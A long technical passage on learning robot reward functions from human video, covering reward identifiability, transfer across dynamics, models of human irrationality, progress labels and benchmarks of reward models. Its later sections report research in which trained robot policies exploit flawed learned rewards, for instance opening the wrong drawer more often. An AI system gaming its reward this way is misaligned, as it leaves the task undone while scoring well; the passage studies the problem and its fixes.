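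The three people behave differently in front of a drawer that closes by itself. The first still pushes it 90 per cent of the time, and the third almost always does. The second waits, and pushes it only about once in 900 times. A robot that had learned the wrong reward would match the person perfectly in the first kitchen but could do the opposite of what the person would do in the next.

Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting unknowns. With two states and two actions, there are four unknown rewards. The policy supplies only one independent number per state, because the probabilities of pushing and waiting add up to 1, so two unknowns remain, one for each state. Without the randomness bonus, the behaviour reveals even less. It shows only that the chosen action was at least as good as the other, which would also be true if every reward were zero.

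### When shaping is harmless

The terms containing $v$ resemble potential shaping. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and others proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics. The drawer rewards disagree in a new kitchen, which may seem to conflict with this result.

This is because shaping depends on the state that actually follows, whereas the formula averages over the demonstrator's dynamics and assigns the result to the action. The reward for a push is 9 lower in the second row than in the first because pushing closed the demonstrator's drawer. Waiting in front of a self-closing drawer has the same result but avoids this penalty. If the reward subtracted 9 whenever the drawer closed, whatever the cause, the person would still push 90 per cent of the time.

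Rewards learned from video usually score images of what happened, not the actions that caused it. This prevents the mistake in the drawer example, but not every mistake of this kind.

### What a second demonstrator adds

Someone who watched the same person use both the self-closing drawer and the other one could tell which reward was right. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided that their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. The constant doesn't matter here, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

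Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the same reward, with that demonstrator's values as unknowns. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

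where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank counts the independent equations. There are $2|S|$ unknown values, and the one that remains free is the harmless constant. For the two drawers, the rank is 3, which is exactly $2\times2-1$.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential function in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward.

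Limiting the kind of reward can make a second demonstrator unnecessary. If the reward may depend only on whether the drawer is open, the person's 90 per cent is enough to show that a closed drawer must be worth about 1.9 more per step than an open one. Rolland and colleagues note that this works when the available actions have sufficiently varied effects. This is encouraging for video methods, whose rewards also depend only on what the camera sees. But the calculation still requires knowing the probability and effect of each action.

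Some parts of a reward can't be recovered from demonstrations, however many people provide them. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state, such as the weather. A person may prefer to close drawers on sunny days, or may simply like sunshine. Liking sunshine doesn't affect what they do with a drawer, so their behaviour can't reveal it.

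This need not harm a robot, which can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore derived a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the experts' observed behaviour trains an optimal policy in a particular new environment. In a simulated grid with random wind, they learned a reward from four experts who faced different mixtures of wind directions. The learned reward did not match the true one, but it still trained an optimal policy for a new mixture. The outcome could differ if a robot could control something the demonstrators couldn't, such as a ceiling light that was always on in their videos.

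### When two environments are almost the same

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer, but real data contain errors. Cao and colleagues had already warned that their equations could be solvable and still magnify small errors. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme case with two states, in which the true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

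In the first environment, the next state is bad 75 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does. In the second, it is bad 25 per cent of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there. The two environments pass the rank test no matter how small this effect is. But since actions make almost no difference, both experts act almost at random. A reward with the wrong sign, −1 in the good state, fits the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly.

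The mistake shows up in a third environment, where an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave. An agent trained on the wrong reward tends to leave. If it always left, it would spend half its time in the bad state, because the dynamics return it to the good state after one step.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with a measure of how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave the best behaviour there unaffected. In a simplified picture, each set is a line, and the true reward lies near the point where two lines cross. If they cross at a wide angle, the reward is confined to a small region even when the lines are known only approximately. That region becomes long and thin if the lines are almost parallel, and it may then include rewards with the wrong sign.

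The relevant angle $\theta$ is the second principal angle between the two sets (the first is always zero, because of the harmless constant). If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics is within

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of optimal for the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Narrowing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the guaranteed error about 66 times as large. The constants tend to make the bound very loose, so it is better as a guide to what matters than as a forecast. In simulated grids with two experts in different winds, the learned reward did transfer better when stronger winds made the environments more different.

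They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert in one environment transfers approximately to others with sufficiently similar dynamics. This may be why a reward learned from people can work for a robot whose gripper moves objects much as a hand does, though nobody seems to have measured the angle between a person's dynamics and a robot's.

### Choosing what to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the expert gives each demonstration. It first gets a demonstration in every available environment to form a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain.

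They tested this on 100 small mazes with the same reward but different walls. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 taken from each maze in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was better than another. An attempt that cannot succeed can therefore be informative to this learner because it has a map of the walls, whereas failed attempts ruined XIRL's reward. A video method would need information that a drawer was locked before it could learn anything sensible from a person who tugged at it and gave up.

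In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated environments, testing each method on 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations from a varied set. The worst loss in return was 0.13 when the learner chose the demonstrations and 0.20 when it took the environments in turn. Methods that saw only one environment lost 0.24 if they learned a reward and 0.20 if they copied the expert. With too little variety in the environments, a learned reward can therefore generalise worse than imitation.

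If none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, no choice of demonstrations can remove the error in that part. The experiments also used only small environments with a list of possible states, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### What video leaves out

Video meets few of the conditions for these theorems. The theorems assume either a known policy or enough demonstrations to estimate one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert for a simple grid. SSv2 has only 62 drawer-closing clips, and probably almost no two of them start from the same state.

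Applying the theorems also requires knowing which action the person took and what the alternatives would have done. The rank test compares the effects of the same action in two environments, but curling five fingers and closing a two-jawed gripper are not the same action. XIRL uses several bodies, which is informally a case of several experts, but it does not test whether their dynamics differ enough. For HOLD, Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a person and a robot can share a time-to-goal distance only if their actions and observations match one to one and have the same effects.

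Pooling clips from different people can add further errors. The theorems keep each expert's behaviour and dynamics separate from those of other experts, while most video methods mix all the clips together. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, argue that a network trained on such a mixture can learn to reward the habits of whoever supplied most of the clips. They identify a similar risk when actions are missing, because the network may attribute to the resulting state something that depends on who was acting. They therefore keep the sources separate and favour features that indicate good behaviour in the same way for every source. In their experiments, policies trained on these rewards performed better when the dynamics changed. SSv2 and Ego4D could in principle be divided by person or place, but how a drawer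 slides or how strong someone is would remain unknown.

Rewards learned from video may still work. The theorems concern every reward that fits the behaviour, but a trained network learns only one, which may be good. VIP's results with real objects suggest that it sometimes is. However, a close fit to human footage is not enough to show that a reward is right for a robot.

### A wall between the robot and the goal

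HOLD and VIP have a more specific problem, because they reward the robot with something like a person's value function. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the value function is the part that behaviour does not determine. Assuming that people take short routes makes it possible to determine the value function, but only for a person's body.

Suppose that a low wall stands between position B and the goal. A person at B can reach over the wall, so the learned distance there is 1. A robot arm can't reach over it. It has to take four steps around the wall, through positions where the learned distance is 4, and arrives at the goal on the fifth step. An episode lasts ten steps, with no discounting, and the robot can stay at the goal once it gets there. The total rewards are:

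| Reward at each step | Stay at B | Go around the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the learned distance | −10 | −16 |
| Fall in the learned distance | 0 | 1 |

With the reward in the top row, which has the same form as HOLD's, the robot does best to stay at B. A human at B is one step from the goal, but the robot cannot take that step. HOLD's ranking condition fails here because the robot is further from the goal at B than at the positions along the detour. More time would help, because after 16 steps the penalty for waiting at B exceeds the penalty for taking the detour.

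With the reward in the bottom row, the robot first loses 3 by moving from distance 1 to distance 4, then gains 4 when it reaches the goal. The intermediate distances cancel out, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. An error in an intermediate distance can make learning harder, but it can't raise the total reward for finishing in the wrong position.

Discounting weakens this advantage because the loss comes before the gain. With no time limit, both rewards favour staying at B if the discount factor is below about 0.93, and the detour if it is higher. The two forms agree here for the reason given in the comparison of VIP with HOLD.

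True potential-based shaping has no such threshold, but it needs another reward to define the task. The safest use of a distance learned from human video is therefore to add it as shaping to a reward for success, which does not change the goal, whatever the person's body could do. The whole task is then no longer learned from video.

In HOLD's experiments, the first form nevertheless worked better. But the arm had no wall to get around, so the tests did not include the kind of case where that form fails.

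### What people want and how well they plan

All these results assume that the demonstrator plans well, apart from some randomness. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't fit this model. Not knowing how well a person plans creates a second ambiguity, which observing that person in more environments does not resolve.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. For example, someone who closes a drawer may want it closed and plan well, want it open but always choose the worst possible action for that goal, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

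Unlike with the drawers, more environments don't help here, because the second of these people would also do the opposite of what they wanted in every other kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that picks a reward from all those that fit the behaviour can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy would lose.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so "wants it closed and plans well" is barely simpler than "wants it open and plans perfectly badly". The fixed routine is simpler still, since its program only has to list what the person does. A realistic account also has to describe the person's actual biases, including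 why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The argument that realistic accounts are more complex is partly conjecture, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language. The problem of the reversed reward, however, does not depend on that conjecture. As the follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in ordinary science. They are not interchangeable for a robot, because it acts on the reward, and one reward would have it close the drawer while the other would have it pull the drawer open.

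Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. A machine could use these assumptions too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. One is that people plan nearly optimally. The other is that the learner already knows what people want in some tasks, and can study their planning there. In both cases, people are also supposed to plan in the same way across similar tasks. A neural network learned the planner from 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum true reward an optimal agent would earn by following the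 inferred reward:

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum, per cent |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67 |
| Optimal apart from random mistakes | 80 |
| Learned, with rewards known in some tasks | 90 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 85–86 |
| Learned, with neither assumption | About 0 |

The last row supports the impossibility result, and the two above it show that fairly weak assumptions can help a lot. But the network was an imperfect planner. With an optimal demonstrator, it recovered about 87 per cent of the maximum, compared with 98 per cent for an exact planning algorithm. The exact algorithm, however, did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators. All the demonstrators were programs moving around small grids, so it is unclear how well either approach would work with human demonstrators.

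Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies between a person and two possible rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is optimistic can tell which one they prefer.

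### From closing a drawer to human values

The second ambiguity is small for a short clip of household work. We can reasonably assume that a person who closes a drawer meant to close it, and every method for learning from video makes some assumption of this kind. The assumption can be wrong for a particular clip, such as one of someone pretending to close a drawer, but a human viewer can usually tell.

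Inferring human values is much harder, because observers have no comparable way to check. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on learning values from behaviour, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes they know about it may infer that they enjoy something along the way. People also follow social norms they don't share, give in to temptation, and change their minds over the years. A short clip may show only one step of a plan and not its purpose. For example, a four-second clip of someone closing a drawer can't show whether they value tidiness, are hiding a present or want to protect a toddler's fingers.

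More varied footage would help distinguish values from norms, since someone who acts on a supposed value in one setting and ignores it in another may only have been following a norm. But the footage would not show which of their choices were mistakes. One reader, commenting on the summary, names poor planning and false beliefs as the central obstacles, and expects that asking people to compare outcomes would work better than IRL.

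Shah told Filan in an interview that he began the work on biases because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise some utility function, which people would have to get right. He no longer agreed with this. He also mostly accepted that it is reasonable to use a simple model in which people choose better actions more often. The weakness of this model is that it treats a mistake people make every time as something they want.

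## Whether later in the video means closer to the goal

HOLD and VIP do without task labels by assuming that each frame of a video is closer to the goal than the one before. This counts every second of a clip as progress, including any that the person spends on something else. Suppose that putting a cup in a drawer and closing it takes ten seconds, but the phone rings after four, and the person talks for 20 seconds before finishing. The clip now lasts 30 seconds, and methods that learn from time give its frames these labels:

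| Moment in the clip | Work left, seconds | Labelled time to goal, seconds | Labelled fraction complete | Fraction without the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone rings (second 4) | 6 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Call ends (second 24) | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Drawer closed (second 30) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the label is the time to the last frame, as it can be in HOLD-R, the frames before the call get labels of 26 to 30 seconds instead of 6 to 10. Verghese and Atkeson object to this bias. Labels that give the fraction of the clip, as in TimeRewarder, are wrong after the call as well, and the call accounts for two thirds of the labelled progress.

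The damage may be smaller than it appears from these numbers, because HOLD only needs to put states in the right order. If one clip in ten has such a call, the average label is 12 seconds at the start and 8 seconds just before the phone rings. Both are two seconds too high, so their order is still correct. The frames during the call are a bigger problem, because their labels fall from 26 seconds to 6, with an average of 16, although nothing changes. If the network recognises these frames because nobody is near the drawer, it will place a half-finished task further from the goal than one that has not begun. A robot that put the cup in the drawer and briefly withdrew its arm would then appear to have moved further from the goal.

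HOLD-C uses no time labels that could be wrong, but its training pushes apart frames separated by more than 0.4 seconds. During the 20-second call, it can only do this by using an irrelevant difference, such as a moving shadow. A call that long could easily fit in an uncut Ego4D recording, but not in a four-second SSv2 clip.

### Repeated motion, retries and lost progress

Some tasks look the same at different stages. If a spoon passes the same point in a bowl with eight, six, four and two seconds of stirring left, a network that sees one image at a time can do no better than predict the average, five seconds, each time. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe progress as depending on what has already happened, so a single image may not contain enough information to estimate it.

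People also make mistakes and correct them. A hand that drops the cup and picks it up again is briefly further from the goal, but its time label keeps falling. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, tested several reward models on demonstrations in which a person steering a robot had to retry part of a task. Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.994 with elapsed time in clean successes. But it scored the moments before a mistake higher than the start of the correction only 8.6 per cent of the time.

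This problem is hard to see in human video datasets because they mostly show successes, in which the task usually progresses as time passes. A network can fit these videos by learning to track either elapsed time or task progress. The difference matters once a robot starts to practise and fails, because time can then pass without progress towards the goal.

### A benchmark of real failures

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark built from attempts in which later moments are often no closer to the goal. Its 1,117 real-robot videos cover 52 tasks and five embodiments, three with one arm and two with two. The videos include several camera views of the same attempts, so there are fewer attempts than videos. Annotators marked completions, failures and reversals, and a program turned these events into a score over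 time. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero.

Four groups of videos, which the researchers call contrast suites, each separate the task from something that usually accompanies it:

- Action–Effect includes motion without its result, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint includes competent movements with the wrong object, destination or order.
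- Persistence/Reversal compares achievements that last with achievements that the robot later undoes.
- Visibility includes camera views that hide the evidence needed to judge the task.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models from 14 methods, seven general-purpose VLMs, and a model that chooses between fixed answers. They checked whether each score rose or fell when the task did, using 17,381 one-second changes, of which 1,702 were falls. For falls, precision $P$ is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall $R$ is the share of real falls that the model found. These combine into

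$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$F_1$ is calculated the same way for rises, and Macro-F1 is the average of the two. One control predicts "rising" regardless of the video. Since 90.2 per cent of the changes are rises, its $F_1$ is about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, which gives a Macro-F1 of 0.474. That is higher than the scores of 9 of the 18 specialised models that could work from a single camera.

A second control uses elapsed time as its score. On successful attempts, its correlation with time is 1.000 by construction, higher than that of any model. The same correlation is a common measure of how good a reward model is. The table compares this control with some of the models:

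| Evaluator | Correlation with time in successes | Rises found, per cent | Falls found, per cent | Predicted falls that were real, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 100 | 0 | – |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 26.3 | 4.4 | 20.9 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 87.1 | 26.3 | 18.1 |
| RynnValue, 4 billion parameters | 0.459 | 67.7 | 50.7 | 15.3 |
| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 73.0 | 42.2 | 16.7 |
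| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 91.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 59.8 | 24.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | – | 92.0 | 35.5 | 32.6 |

VLAC-Cut had the best $F_1$ for falls among the specialised models with one camera view, but nearly three quarters of its predicted falls were false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, raised far fewer false alarms when given the whole video, but missed three quarters of the falls. RoboReward did badly partly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes, and the benchmark counts an unchanged score as a miss.

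Final scores were much better at ranking whole attempts. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. Of the tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all were full successes, compared with 93 per cent for RoboReward and 47 per cent for a random selection. RoboReward was therefore among the best at filtering attempts, even though it found almost none of the falls.

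Errors were especially hard to detect when the robot put an object in the wrong place. The seven general-purpose models detected many of the falls in progress that followed a dropped object, but after a misplaced one they detected at most 35 per cent of the falls when shown two frames at a time, and at most 6 per cent when shown the whole video. When the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven still predicted a rise in progress in more than half of the comparisons between two frames. None of the 27 evaluators could answer that there was too little evidence.

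The results on falls need some caution. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, where the program withdraws credit it gave provisionally during the attempt. A model that never gave this credit would have nothing to withdraw, so some of its misses may reflect a different definition of progress. Only 66 falls involved the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and these came from seven attempts. The evidence that scores track elapsed time is also modest. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with time than with task progress on most of the attempts where the two differed, but the typical gap between the correlations was at most 0.05.

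Another benchmark, *RoboValue* (2026), also found that models can follow forward progress accurately but still detect setbacks poorly. This persisted when the robot or the environment changed.

### What this means for HOLD and VIP

RRM-Bench-1K mostly tests models that take an instruction in words, and it does not test HOLD or VIP, so its results bear on those two only indirectly. A model that receives a whole video can learn to count frames, but HOLD and VIP cannot, because they score one image against a goal image. If a shelf falls over, the image stops resembling the goal, and their scores may well drop. They should have more trouble with stirring, where the image does not show how much is left to do.

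*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes VIP in a small comparison, based on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. Each attempt received a point whenever a model's estimate of its progress reached a new high. With VIP, the failed attempt received 82 per cent as many points as the successful one. The figure was 88 per cent with Robometer, 97 per cent with GVL and 50 per cent with RARM, the paper's own method. One pair of attempts proves little, and this is not how VIP normally calculates its reward. But the result fits Verghese and Atkeson's observation that VIP rewarded an arm that had missed the microwave's handle.

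### Repairs and the labels they need

One repair creates failures out of successes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, stop a video of a successful attempt at a random frame $i$ and play up to $k$ frames backwards from there. If the full video has $T$ frames, the progress labels are

$$\frac1T,\ \frac2T,\ \dots,\ \frac iT,\ \frac{i-1}{T},\ \dots,\ \frac{i-k}{T}$$

In a ten-frame video where a gripper grasps a cup at frame 6, rewinding three frames gives labels that climb to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The rewound video looks roughly like a gripper losing the cup. The network also learns to predict zero progress when a video doesn't match its instruction. The researchers mark only the first frame's position, to keep the network from inferring progress from the position of each frame.

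Rewinding needs no labels, and TimeRewarder's reversed pairs work in much the same way, but ReWiND as a whole does need labels. It trains on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus about 356,000 other robot recordings with instructions. During practice, a person also tells the robot when it has succeeded.

Rewound video is a limited substitute for video of real failures. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, but in a rewound video the cup moves back along the gripper's path. Stirring played backwards is still stirring, but it is labelled as losing progress. Rewinding also doesn't solve the problem of the phone call, because 20 idle seconds look the same in both directions.

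RARM shortens the period over which the passage of time has to indicate progress. It trains on five-frame clips of ordinary unlabelled video, learning to match clips from the same part of a video and to distinguish them from other clips and reversed ones. The scene only has to change in some direction during a clip, so a long interruption elsewhere in the video does little harm. The information about the task comes from one successful demonstration, provided when the robot starts work. RARM finds the part of the demonstration that best matches the robot's latest frames and gives a reward only if the match is strong and further along than any earlier one.

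On a real two-armed robot, 90 practice attempts with RARM raised the number of successful clothes folds from 2 to 25 out of 30. Robometer's reward raised it to 9, and a success signal alone raised it to 7. Yang and colleagues warn that large differences in body or camera view could weaken the matching and repetitive tasks remain difficult.

Real failures provide examples that rewinding cannot. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores of ReWiND, GVL and a third model, Robo-Dopamine, with people's judgements of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools; guessing would give 50. The researchers then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped, but videos improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Accuracy on tool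 use and pouring improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment. The researchers chose these scores using people's judgements of which attempt was better.

Training on real failures may not be enough either. VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts with failures and recoveries, yet in RRM-Bench-1K it detected only 15 per cent of the cases where the robot lost progress it had made. It also gave half of the failed attempts in the first two suites a final score typical of successful ones.

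Qin and colleagues instead have people label the moment each correction starts. Their model, ReTVL, learns that the value should fall before this moment and rise after it, and uses ordinary time labels elsewhere. It scored the moments before a mistake above the start of the correction 74 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a model trained with progress labels alone. Its values still rose over time in successful attempts without mistakes. Using ReTVL to weight the recorded steps a robot copied gave an average success rate of 80 per cent over four real tasks, compared with 63 per cent using the progress-only model and 41 per cent when every step was weighted equally.

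Other methods divide a task into stages and measure progress within each one. A setback then shows up as a return to an earlier stage, but if the model mistakes the stage, its progress estimate is wrong too. The repairs differ in how much task information they bring back:

| Repair | What people add |
|---|---|
| Reversed or rewound clips | Nothing for the reversal itself |
| ReWiND as a whole | Instructions, robot demonstrations, a success signal |
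| RARM | One successful demonstration of each task |
| Real failures | The task, and which attempts failed or were worse |
| ReTVL | Instructions, outcomes and the start of each correction |
| Stage labels | The stages of each task, unless software infers them |

### What training does with a flawed score

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a robot's occasional error can become a habit. Tian and colleagues give two examples of attempts that only look right. In one, a robot lifts a lid as instructed but knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid. In the other, it pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate. In both, the scores from at least two of the three models kept rising through the mistake.

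Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the effect of training a policy on scores like these. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained it with Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward was the simulator's true success signal, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer hardly changed. RoboReward's scores caused the same problem.

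The trained policies behaved similarly on a real arm. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before training, whereas training with the true signal raised the rate only to 10.0 per cent.

Beforehand, Robometer had scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, which made it look reliable, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little and were easy to recognise. It scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time.

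Training usually limits how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the original probability of an attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of this limit, then the best policy makes each attempt's probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Before training, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt earned the average score for its outcome, training with $\beta=0.5$ would raise successes from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 23 per cent, while the other failures would become less common. An unwanted outcome can therefore become more common even when the reward ranks it below success, as long as it scores above average.

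Stronger optimisation favours whatever has the highest scores. In a few of Luo and colleagues' experiments, the wrong drawer had the highest scores, and the success rate fell. Gentler training did not solve the problem, because the wrong drawer became more common at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point.

These experiments concern confusion between objects rather than time, but the same reasoning should apply to HOLD and VIP. An arm that copies the pose in the goal image without moving the object, as HOLD's did with the puck, probably scores higher than one that waves about, so training would make this behaviour more common.

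Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that can be run before training. It involves sorting 120 to 512 of the initial policy's attempts by outcome and comparing the average scores. In tasks like the drawer, the reward is unsafe if a known kind of failure scores above the average of all attempts. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a similar one instead. They predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

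They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, and Robometer scores the altered images. Errors involving the wrong drawer were then no more common than with the true success signal. This method needs no outcome labels, but the instruction has to identify the right object, so it does not suit a reward without a task description.

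### Why choosing is easier than training

A reward can identify the best of several finished attempts as long as it ranks them correctly. Suppose a reward wrongly adds 0.01 for every second that passes. If ten attempts last 30 seconds each, every score rises by 0.3 and the best attempt still ranks first. But a robot trained on the same reward can learn to use up the time limit. The robot also receives a reward at every step, so a false rise halfway through an attempt encourages whatever it was doing at that moment, even if the final score is correct.

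The range of behaviour also matters, because a program that selects among recordings can only be misled by mistakes already in those recordings, whereas a robot in training can find new ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to follow the task more faithfully when a policy optimises harder against that reward.

Selection can still fail, depending on the kind of mistakes in the attempts. Robometer would do little better than chance at choosing between a robot that opened the right drawer and one that opened the wrong drawer. On RRM-Bench-1K, TOPReward picked the most complete attempt less often than a random choice would have.

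VIP's results on real robots are consistent with this difference. Its reward helped when used to weight steps in successful recordings, where the robot had no chance to search for errors in the reward, but it made a robot that learned by practising perform worse. The tasks and learning methods also differed, so other causes are possible.
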